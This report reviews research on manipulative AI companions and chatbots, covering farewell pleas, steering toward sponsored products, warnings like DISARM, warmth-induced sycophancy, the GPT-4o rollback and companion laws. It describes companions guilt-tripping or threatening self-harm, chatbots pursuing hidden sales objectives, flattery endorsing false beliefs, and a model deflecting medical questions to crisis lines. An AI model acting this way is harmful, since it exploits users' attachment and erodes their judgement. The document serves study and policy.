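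Real users can be far more attached to a companion than anyone is likely to become to Jessie in fifteen minutes. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that an earlier study by De Freitas found about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described something like grief. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a newer study in which some users grieved after an update to a companion's personality.

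Attachment doesn't necessarily make pressure harder to notice. Someone who hears "don't go" every evening may learn that the companion always says it and always seems fine the next day, and so begin to ignore it. But repetition could also make the plea seem like a normal part of the relationship.

### Accounts from long-term users

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion for anywhere from a few months or less to two years. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

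One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she truly loved him. She kept swearing that she did, and he seemed to her insecure deep down. But she also said his unprompted messages "may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She then said he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they were talking.

She recognised that the company might be steering her, but she still believed the companion's need was real. Her account therefore doesn't fit a simple division between users who notice manipulation and users who don't. If a questionnaire had asked whether she had noticed any manipulation, she could have answered yes, but that answer wouldn't have shown how little noticing it changed her view of him.

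Other participants easily recognised pressure. A Character.AI user wanted to break up with a companion who insulted her and told her what to wear, but he threatened to kill himself if she left. She found this frightening even though she knew he wasn't real, and it put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had created the companion and based him on a mentally ill character from a book the woman didn't know. Someone who knew the book might have seen the threat as part of the story rather than as abuse.

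Another woman's Character.AI companion sent her jealous notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend. She noticed the pressure and disliked the notifications, but she had already adapted by calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" in chats because the companion responded better to that.

A Replika user's case is closer to the farewell experiments. After finishing an exam, she decided to delete the app because she no longer needed its support. Unlike Jessie's visitors, she had a settled reason to leave, but her companion's emotional response still made her reconsider: "Maybe I shouldn't delete the app." She eventually ended the relationship.

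Only a few of the accounts concern appearance. One man wanted to leave Kindroid, an app with animated companions, but couldn't stick to his decision. The companions waved, and their faces and mouths moved when they talked. "I was like, oh god, I need to get back on Kindroid," he said. The animation drew him back, and he could describe exactly what attracted him. If his experience is typical, a lifelike avatar may make a companion harder to leave, though users may notice its pull just as easily.

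Some users connected a companion's behaviour with its maker's income. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. Having to pay made the company's financial interest visible, which a plea to stay doesn't do.

Chen and Hiniker call such conduct "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that serve the product's interests by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. Their interviews and chat excerpts show that companions try to keep users, but not why. Several participants were dating general-purpose assistants. One of these assistants, a ChatGPT companion, told a tired student that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. That message may have come as much from the character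 the student and the model had developed together as from any plan of OpenAI's.

The study had 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships, so it can't show how common any of this is. The participants also chose which excerpts to share.

Larger collections of complaints have a similar limitation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, mentions a taxonomy of harmful companion behaviour that Zhang and colleagues built from conversations posted on Reddit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes chatbots that act as if they had a stake in the relationship, with phrases such as "the love that we shared", and argues that this exploits users' attachment and guilt. Guilt had no detectable role in the farewell experiments, so long-term users may be responding to something a short chat can't reproduce.

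People complain only about what bothers them. A Reddit post complaining about a clingy companion shows that the user noticed something, but users who took the same behaviour for affection have nothing to complain about, and may post it as a sweet moment. Researchers can therefore use complaints to identify tactics, but not to estimate what share of them users miss.

### When users approve

Records of ordinary use avoid some of this bias because they include people who had no complaint. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which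 occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. User ratings may therefore not expose manipulative companions. Users may approve of a reply because it flatters them or makes a hard decision for them.

Users' later reactions depended on what had gone wrong. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude endorsed still held them. Someone can quickly learn from a quarrel with a partner that a message was a mistake, but may never get such a clear sign that a belief is false. The researchers could see regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so they will have missed people who realised their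 mistake later.

Disempowerment differs from manipulation because many of these users asked for the script or verdict they got, whereas nobody asks a companion to make them feel guilty for leaving. The thumbs-up also measures whether people liked a reply, and people can like flattery even when they recognise it.

In the 4,150 conversations where Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of attachment, the great majority of users seemed attached to the AI itself, and a minority to a constructed character with its own name and backstory. So strong attachment doesn't require a designed persona. But the proportions could easily be different on Character.AI, where users come for the characters.

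## Does noticing manipulation protect people from it?

The three views of persona differ on whether a face or a friendly manner makes manipulation harder to notice, but all three depend on the assumption that noticing it helps protect people. If people give in to a tactic even after they spot it, a persona could still do harm without making manipulation harder to notice.

### What people flagged and what they followed

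Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded both what people noticed and what they did in their experiment with scripted dark patterns. They were testing AI Watchdog, a separate program that monitors a chat and appears beside it as an animated dog. They randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example. In the last two groups, when the program detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected type and asked a question about the message. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

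| Group | Dark patterns flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

80% of participants flagged none of the ten scripted dark patterns, and the median participant in every group flagged nothing. Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. With this warning, 13% of people chose the overpriced hotel, compared with 50% of those without help. Yet people who received the warning flagged about as few turns as those without help, and afterwards they didn't rate dark patterns as more present (3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for those without help).

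Someone who sees a barking dog has little reason to click a flag as well, so the lack of extra flags is not very surprising. The low manipulation rating is harder to explain, since the dog had barked about thirteen times on average. People who had turned down the worst suggestions may have remembered the conversation as less manipulative.

About four of those thirteen warnings came at turns scripted to be harmless. The compliance figures cover only manipulative turns, so they don't show whether the dog helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones or made them refuse more suggestions of both kinds.

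The groups were also small. Only 30 people in the experiment flagged a scripted dark pattern, about six per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference in noticing. The briefed groups flagged nearly three times as many turns as the group without help, and the test for differences between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The share of suggestions they followed was about 12 percentage points lower, which also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). The experiment therefore doesn't show that briefings fail. It also doesn't show that requiring a reply makes a warning worse, because the two warning groups did not differ significantly.

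In the results for individual tactics, noticing seems to give little protection. Participants flagged sycophancy 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. They flagged humanlike claims, such as "I still remember the smell of the bread", more often than any other tactic (14%), but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them.

However, these are averages across all participants. If everyone who flagged a humanlike claim had refused the suggestion and 85% of the others had accepted it, the overall acceptance rate would still have been about 73%. Some people may also have noticed the claim but had no reason to refuse, since a bakery may be good even if the chatbot recommending it can't remember the smell of bread.

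Participants who trusted AI more reported less awareness of dark patterns and also followed more suggestions (r = 0.22), though following the suggestions may have increased their trust rather than the reverse. People who were better at telling real headlines from false ones flagged slightly more dark patterns (r = 0.19) but were not significantly less likely to follow the suggestions.

### Choosing the promoted book anyway

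*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of people who noticed steering with those of people who didn't. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then said which one they would buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one. The researchers told participants in advance that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

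About 61% correctly said afterwards that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these people knew which book it favoured. They were still significantly more likely to choose that book. The effect seemed stronger among people who hadn't noticed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

This is more direct evidence that people can notice steering and follow it anyway. But the researchers asked participants about influence after they had chosen and paid a bonus for correct answers, so some may have worked it out only when asked. Participants also had little reason to resist, because the two novels had similar prices and ratings, the assistant had instructions not to lie, and a shop's preference for selling one book doesn't make that book worse.

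*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the study in which fewer than one in four people noticed the steering, used newer models. Each of its 2,012 participants chose a book to receive from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
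|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Anyone who noticed no bias received an accuracy score of zero. The warning and labels roughly doubled the accuracy score, but they lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that labels and warnings like these are far from sufficient to protect consumers.

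Even if that is true of labels, noticing could still help. The labels raised the accuracy score by about 17 points, which roughly means that 17 more people in every hundred identified the promotion. Suppose noticing had protected those people completely, so that they chose sponsored books only as often as people whose chatbot merely listed them first. The share of people choosing sponsored books would then have fallen by about six points, close to the drop the researchers found. On this reading, the labels did little because most people still didn't connect the labels with what the chatbot was telling them, as the researchers also suggest.

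Another reading is that everyone in that group knew about the promotion, because the researchers had told them, but many didn't regard open advertising as bias. If so, more than half chose a sponsored book knowing that the chatbot was promoting it. The experiment's results don't show which reading is correct.

The openly enthusiastic chatbot sold more sponsored books than the one that hid its intent, even though users noticed its promotion more often. Much of its influence may have come from what it said about the other books. Users chose sponsored books most often when it added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why people might miss the steering, since a lack of enthusiasm is harder to spot than a sales pitch.

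### Why manipulation can pass for help

People may also notice what a chatbot is doing and see nothing wrong with it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 adults under 30 about eleven pairs of chatbot replies. Only one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. Thirty-one participants recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery.

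Many participants expected a chatbot to be nice, so praise didn't strike them as a tactic. In one scenario, a chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking their medication. One participant called the reply "heart-warming" and had doubts only after seeing a more responsible answer. Other participants paid attention to whether the chatbot had solved the problem and ignored how it spoke to them. A few trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. One woman, who rated her understanding of AI as 1 out of 5, said she would believe a chatbot that told her she was in the top 1–2% for intelligence.

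When participants recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases, or about 18%. This share is approximate because the paper's counts of recognised cases are not fully consistent. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

These participants compared two replies side by side and answered direct questions about manipulation, so they probably noticed more of it than they would have in a live chat.

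Shi and colleagues didn't vary the chatbot's persona, but their interviews suggest one way it could matter. One participant liked a chatbot's unprompted intimate question because he imagined he would be chatting for fun. He might well have been alarmed if his bank's assistant had asked it. A companion's role makes it seem normal for it to flatter users, ask personal questions and say it needs them. Users could therefore understand exactly what Jessie is pleading for and see nothing wrong with it, whether or not Jessie has a face.

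### Warnings and training

DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues presented in October 2026, gives users much more information than a label does. In their experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden objective, such as pushing them towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. The interface also tagged the chatbot's manipulative replies, which participants could open to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

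People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. DISARM also made the chatbot seem much less ethical (d = −0.85), but had a smaller effect on whether people intended to act on the chatbot's advice (d = −0.52).

This is the best evidence that helping people notice manipulation can protect them, because the researchers randomly chose who received the explanations. However, people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to report that it changed their minds. People who knew about the tactics also didn't always object. Among those who had DISARM, 40.5% of messages to the chatbot showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

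DISARM also depends on access to the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which it used to label the tactics. A company with a hidden objective is unlikely to share that plan with users. When the researchers used another model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels showed little agreement with those of two human coders, who agreed only moderately with each other. The researchers also worry that DISARM could become a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking when they would do better to leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warnings would have made them leave sooner.

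Simpler warnings can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models' answers may be one-sided. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. In absolute terms, they reduced attitude change by only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbot didn't change people's views much even without a warning. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

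Unlike this warning, the briefings and shopping labels had no significant effect. The briefings may have helped too, but in groups too small for the effect to be detected. The shopping task was also different. People who distrust a political argument can keep the opinion they already had, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar books has no earlier choice to return to. A companion user who has just said goodbye is more like the person with a political opinion, because they have already decided to leave. A warning might help them stick to that decision, though neither experiment tested this.

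Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning also made people resist sound arguments. In the DISARM experiment, every tagged reply was manipulative by design, so the experiment couldn't show how people would react to false alarms.

Knowing facts about manipulation may not be enough to protect people from it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI failures for themselves. It draws on psychologist William McGuire's theory that exposure to weakened arguments helps people resist stronger ones later. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which training of this kind helped people tell true from false information without making them distrust everything. That result is more encouraging than the reanalyses of the *Bad News* game. But they also cite five studies in which learning to identify emotional manipulation didn't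 help people tell true from false unless they were also prompted to consider accuracy. In their own experiment, people who wrote an example of a dark pattern did about as well as those who had only read the briefing.

### The watchdog is also a persuader

The dismissable warning changed people's choices without measurably increasing what they noticed, and influence that people don't notice is one of the main worries about manipulative chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor is "a second layer of persuasion" and that someone with other aims could use it to steer people. They want independent auditors to check such monitors. They also want the software to run on the user's own device, because a monitor that reads every message could help a company work out which users are easiest to influence.

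Whether the dog itself manipulates people depends on why its warnings worked. The dog named the suspected tactic, asked a question and left the decision to the user, so people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But they may also have refused suggestions simply because the dog barked. Having to write a reply should have made people think harder about the message, yet it had no detectable benefit, so this second explanation remains possible.

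The monitor has its own persona, a dog. The researchers chose a dog because people already know what a watchdog does. They also cite evidence that cute warnings attract attention and encourage careful behaviour. They avoided a human figure because humanlike claims were among the dark patterns they were testing, and because users might have become attached to it. They didn't compare the dog with the same warnings in a plain box, so its appearance may have made no difference.

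### Persona can affect compliance without affecting noticing

In ordinary conversation, a companion's persona may do little to reduce how often people notice manipulation, because they rarely notice it anyway. People without help from the dog flagged only 3.7% of the dark patterns. They followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, so compliance had much more room to rise or fall. If companion users notice equally little, a persona could do most of its harm by making them more willing to follow the companion's suggestions.

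A companion's appearance could also affect people who do notice manipulation. The man who wanted to leave Kindroid knew that its animated characters were drawing him back, but he returned anyway. A user who recognises Jessie's plea as a tactic might close a text chat but find it hard to leave an animated face that looks hurt. Researchers would therefore need to compare how many people stayed in each version, including among those who flagged the plea, because equal rates of flagging would not show that the face was harmless.

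## Does a warmer persona also change what the model does?

The researchers chose Jessie's replies in advance in the farewell experiments, and they scripted the dark patterns in the trip-planning study. Scripts make it easier to measure what users notice, because the amount of manipulation stays fixed. In a real product, a persona could change that amount too. A model made to be affectionate may flatter and plead more often, which would give users more to notice.

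In an invented example, 5 of every 100 turns from a companion with a plain persona are manipulative, and users flag 40% of them. A warmer persona raises the number to 10 and cuts the share users flag to 30%.

| Persona | Manipulative turns per 100 | Share flagged | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| Warm, if only noticing changes | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Warm, if only conduct changes | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
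| Warm, if both change | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

With the warm persona, unnoticed manipulative turns rise from three to seven, mostly because the model manipulates more often. Users also catch three manipulative turns instead of two, so they could feel more alert while missing more than twice as many.

The model's conduct matters even more if users notice very little. If they noticed manipulation at the 4% rate at which people flagged sycophancy in the trip-planning study, users of the plain persona would miss 4.8 of the five manipulative turns on average. A persona that stopped them noticing anything would add only 0.2 missed turns, while one that doubled the number of manipulative turns would add 4.8.

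### How developers give a model a persona

The simplest way to give a model a persona is with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on example replies in the style they want. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the style remains without any instructions.

Many companies add reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's scores reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

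A newer method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as friendliness. Adding the pattern, called a steering vector, strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how models responded when a user asked them partway through a conversation to change their manner, for example to "act more like a tool". Models with a prompted persona shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, but strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. Users may therefore be unable to make a steered companion less warm by asking it to change.

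A change of tone might also change a model's answers, for two main reasons. Models learn from human writing, in which friendly people often soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. Training a model to sound kind may strengthen those habits too. The people who rate replies during training may also prefer a warm answer to a correct one. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments on warmth don't establish either.

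### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. For the training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. They instructed it to use the tone of "a trusted friend" but preserve every factual detail (the instructions appear in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*).

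The researchers then compared the original and warm models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The warm models made more errors on all four, from 4.9 percentage points more on trivia to 8.6 more on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), most models say coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

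Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, and others stated a wrong answer as the user's belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
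| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The result for sadness is worrying for companion apps, because people often turn to a companion when they are upset. When users stated false beliefs, only about four of the 11 extra points of error reflect a greater tendency to agree with users, because warm models already made about seven points more errors when users stated no belief.

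The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points.

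Three of the models did about as well as their original versions, or better, after fine-tuning on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. This suggests that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than fine-tuning for warmth.

### A dispute over the cause

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the training data may harm accuracy more than the warmth does. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies, with the tone unchanged, and it often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm version. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, the Llama model's score fell from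 74% to 65% in both versions.

This weakens the earlier result for small models but doesn't overturn the whole study. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style check only on their three largest models. Small models may lose accuracy after any training of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly when the training makes them warmer.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues then tried 4,803 examples that more closely matched the test questions. Training on warm replies to all of them did little harm to factual accuracy, but it lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, which measures whether a model contradicts the answers it gives without pressure.

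| Model | Honesty before training | Warm replies throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The honesty test is more relevant to manipulation than a medical quiz, because a model can give a wrong answer without steering anyone. The results support using warmth selectively, since the models did better when they were trained to use a warm tone for emotional support and a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere. But the test had only 125 items, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

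Their results on emotion also differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. When users' messages expressed emotions, honesty rose in all six model versions tested, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five. The untuned Llama model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions. A user's distress may make a model more cautious in some tasks and less accurate in others.

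### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk and colleagues studied how a model's warmth affects users over time. They steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to five levels, from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1), with the unsteered model at 0. The relationship-seeking versions used humour, displayed emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in building a bond.

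The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional subjects, and half discussed government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session.

Averaged over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt 10.3 points more understood, on a 100-point scale, than those who used the cold ones. They were also 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. On the scale from tool to friend, they rated the AI 14.5 points closer to a friend, but they didn't find it more helpful.

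The researchers didn't ask directly about trust. The closest measures were reliance, which rose by 2.7 points, and comfort with sharing personal thoughts, which rose by 2.5. These small increases fit the earlier evidence that warmth affects how human a chatbot seems more than how much people trust it.

Attachment peaked at 0.5 on the scale, and the most intense version put some people off, so a companion's maker would gain little by making it as affectionate as possible. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

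People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness about the conversations ending rose over the month, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this would happen to one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. They counted any rise in wanting and any fall in liking, however slight, so many of these cases may be mild.

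The model was also more sycophantic when it was steered to be more relationship-seeking. In automated tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a steering level of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Participants used a narrower range of levels, so the difference in their conversations was probably smaller. In that narrower range, most knowledge and reasoning scores stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. A persona can therefore make a model more agreeable without making it much less accurate on standard tests.

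The study didn't measure whether people noticed the sycophancy. The relationship-seeking versions of the AI also claimed experiences they never had, so their persona was partly misleading.

### Who noticed that GPT-4o had changed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the company meant to improve the model's default personality, but that the model began to praise almost any idea and even supported delusions.

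The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had decided from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

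This is only weak evidence that users are good at noticing sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even if only one in a thousand had noticed the flattery, half a million people could have complained. Users could also compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier, which isn't possible with a companion that has flattered its user from the first day.

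The case doesn't show that warmth caused the sycophancy, either. OpenAI believes that several changes together caused it, including a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewarding what users like could make a model both warmer and more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal faded, which suggests another problem with such ratings, since people may like a manner in one conversation but like it less after a month.

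The update also went against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the goals the company wanted.

OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how the new model's praise for users' questions differed from sycophancy. For an October update, OpenAI added a test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, which is more relevant to companions.

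### Warm personas that hold firm

A persona can also make a model less sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 275 personas to 13 small open models and measured how often each agreed with users' opinions. In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed more often. But most models agreed less on average with a persona than without one. One Llama model agreed 36% of the time without a persona and averaged 5% across the personas. The personas ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, so the lower average doesn't mean that a typical companion persona would make a model less sycophantic.

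Instructions can produce much larger differences. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared how accurately personas answered factual questions after repeated challenges from the user. The default persona ended with 59.6% of its answers correct, an objective persona with 81.9%, and a strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. These personas differed in how readily they yielded to users, so the result doesn't show the effect of warmth alone.

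Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, did test warmth separately from yielding. An AI playing a user pressured eight recent models in conversations of five messages and five replies. Another AI judged whether the model gave in and whether it responded properly to the user's feelings. With a basic prompt, the models failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of conversations. About 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, so single-question tests could miss most failures.

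The researchers then used a prompt to tell four models to show warmth in proportion to the situation but hold their position unless they had a good reason to change it.

| Model | Sycophancy failures with basic prompt | With warm but firm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The models still responded well to users' feelings, with at most two failures in 110 conversations designed to test this. A prompt that stressed accuracy alone reduced sycophancy further, but it made some models cold. The rate at which Gemini failed to respond properly to feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

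Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the warm prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, their result shows that a model can acknowledge that someone is upset without agreeing with them. The test didn't cover pleas for the user to stay, which the wellness app Flourish avoided in the farewell audit.

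## What the evidence supports in rules on persona design and customization

Developers can make a companion warm without letting it give in to users or cling to them, so lawmakers can regulate its conduct without making it cold. Lawmakers could also restrict how companions look, what they claim to be or what users may change. Recent laws focus on claims and conduct and hardly mention appearance. Many protect only minors, although nearly all the experiments on chatbots and manipulation tested adults.

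### New York and California

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars operators from offering twelve kinds of feature to users under 18. The governor signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Eight of the twelve concern the companion's persona. A companion may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them. It may not offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user. The law also bars companions from asking unprompted about the user's feelings, and from using personal details that the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Companions may not deceive minors about the fact that they are machines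 without feelings. The attorney general can extend the list to other features that simulate companionship.

The remaining four ban sexually explicit content; the promotion of self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement to keep secrets or avoid seeking help; and outputs that put engagement ahead of safety.

Jessie's "Please don't leave, I need you!" would break at least two of these rules, because it implies an emotion and makes an emotional appeal. But the reply that kept people longest in the farewell experiment, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", might break none of them. New York's list covers pressure that users already dislike better than pressure they hardly notice.

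California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break.

A second law, SB 1119, replaces those duties towards minors with a much longer set from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, or giving praise out of proportion to the context. Unless a parent changes the settings, companions can't remember earlier conversations or send notifications, and children can chat for at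 most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The clause that deletes the old reminders has no delayed start date, so children may have neither the old protections nor the new ones in the first half of 2027.

### Other states, the European Union and China

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve American states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Ten also impose extra duties towards minors, typically including measures against emotional manipulation and against rewards for staying. Washington forbids companions from claiming to be human to any user.

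Several states also prohibit companions from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to lawyers and dietitians. The Harvard dormitory experiment gives some support to rules about which roles a companion can claim, because many more people let the robot in when it seemed to be delivering cookies.

The EU's AI Act applies to adults as well. Article 5, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. But WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the ban doesn't cover systems that cause no significant harm. Freshfields adds that, in the Commission's view, it may not cover incidental manipulation. A plea that delays a user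 by two minutes would probably be legal. The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would add rules against manipulative interfaces and addictive design. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. This objection is serious if users rarely notice manipulation.

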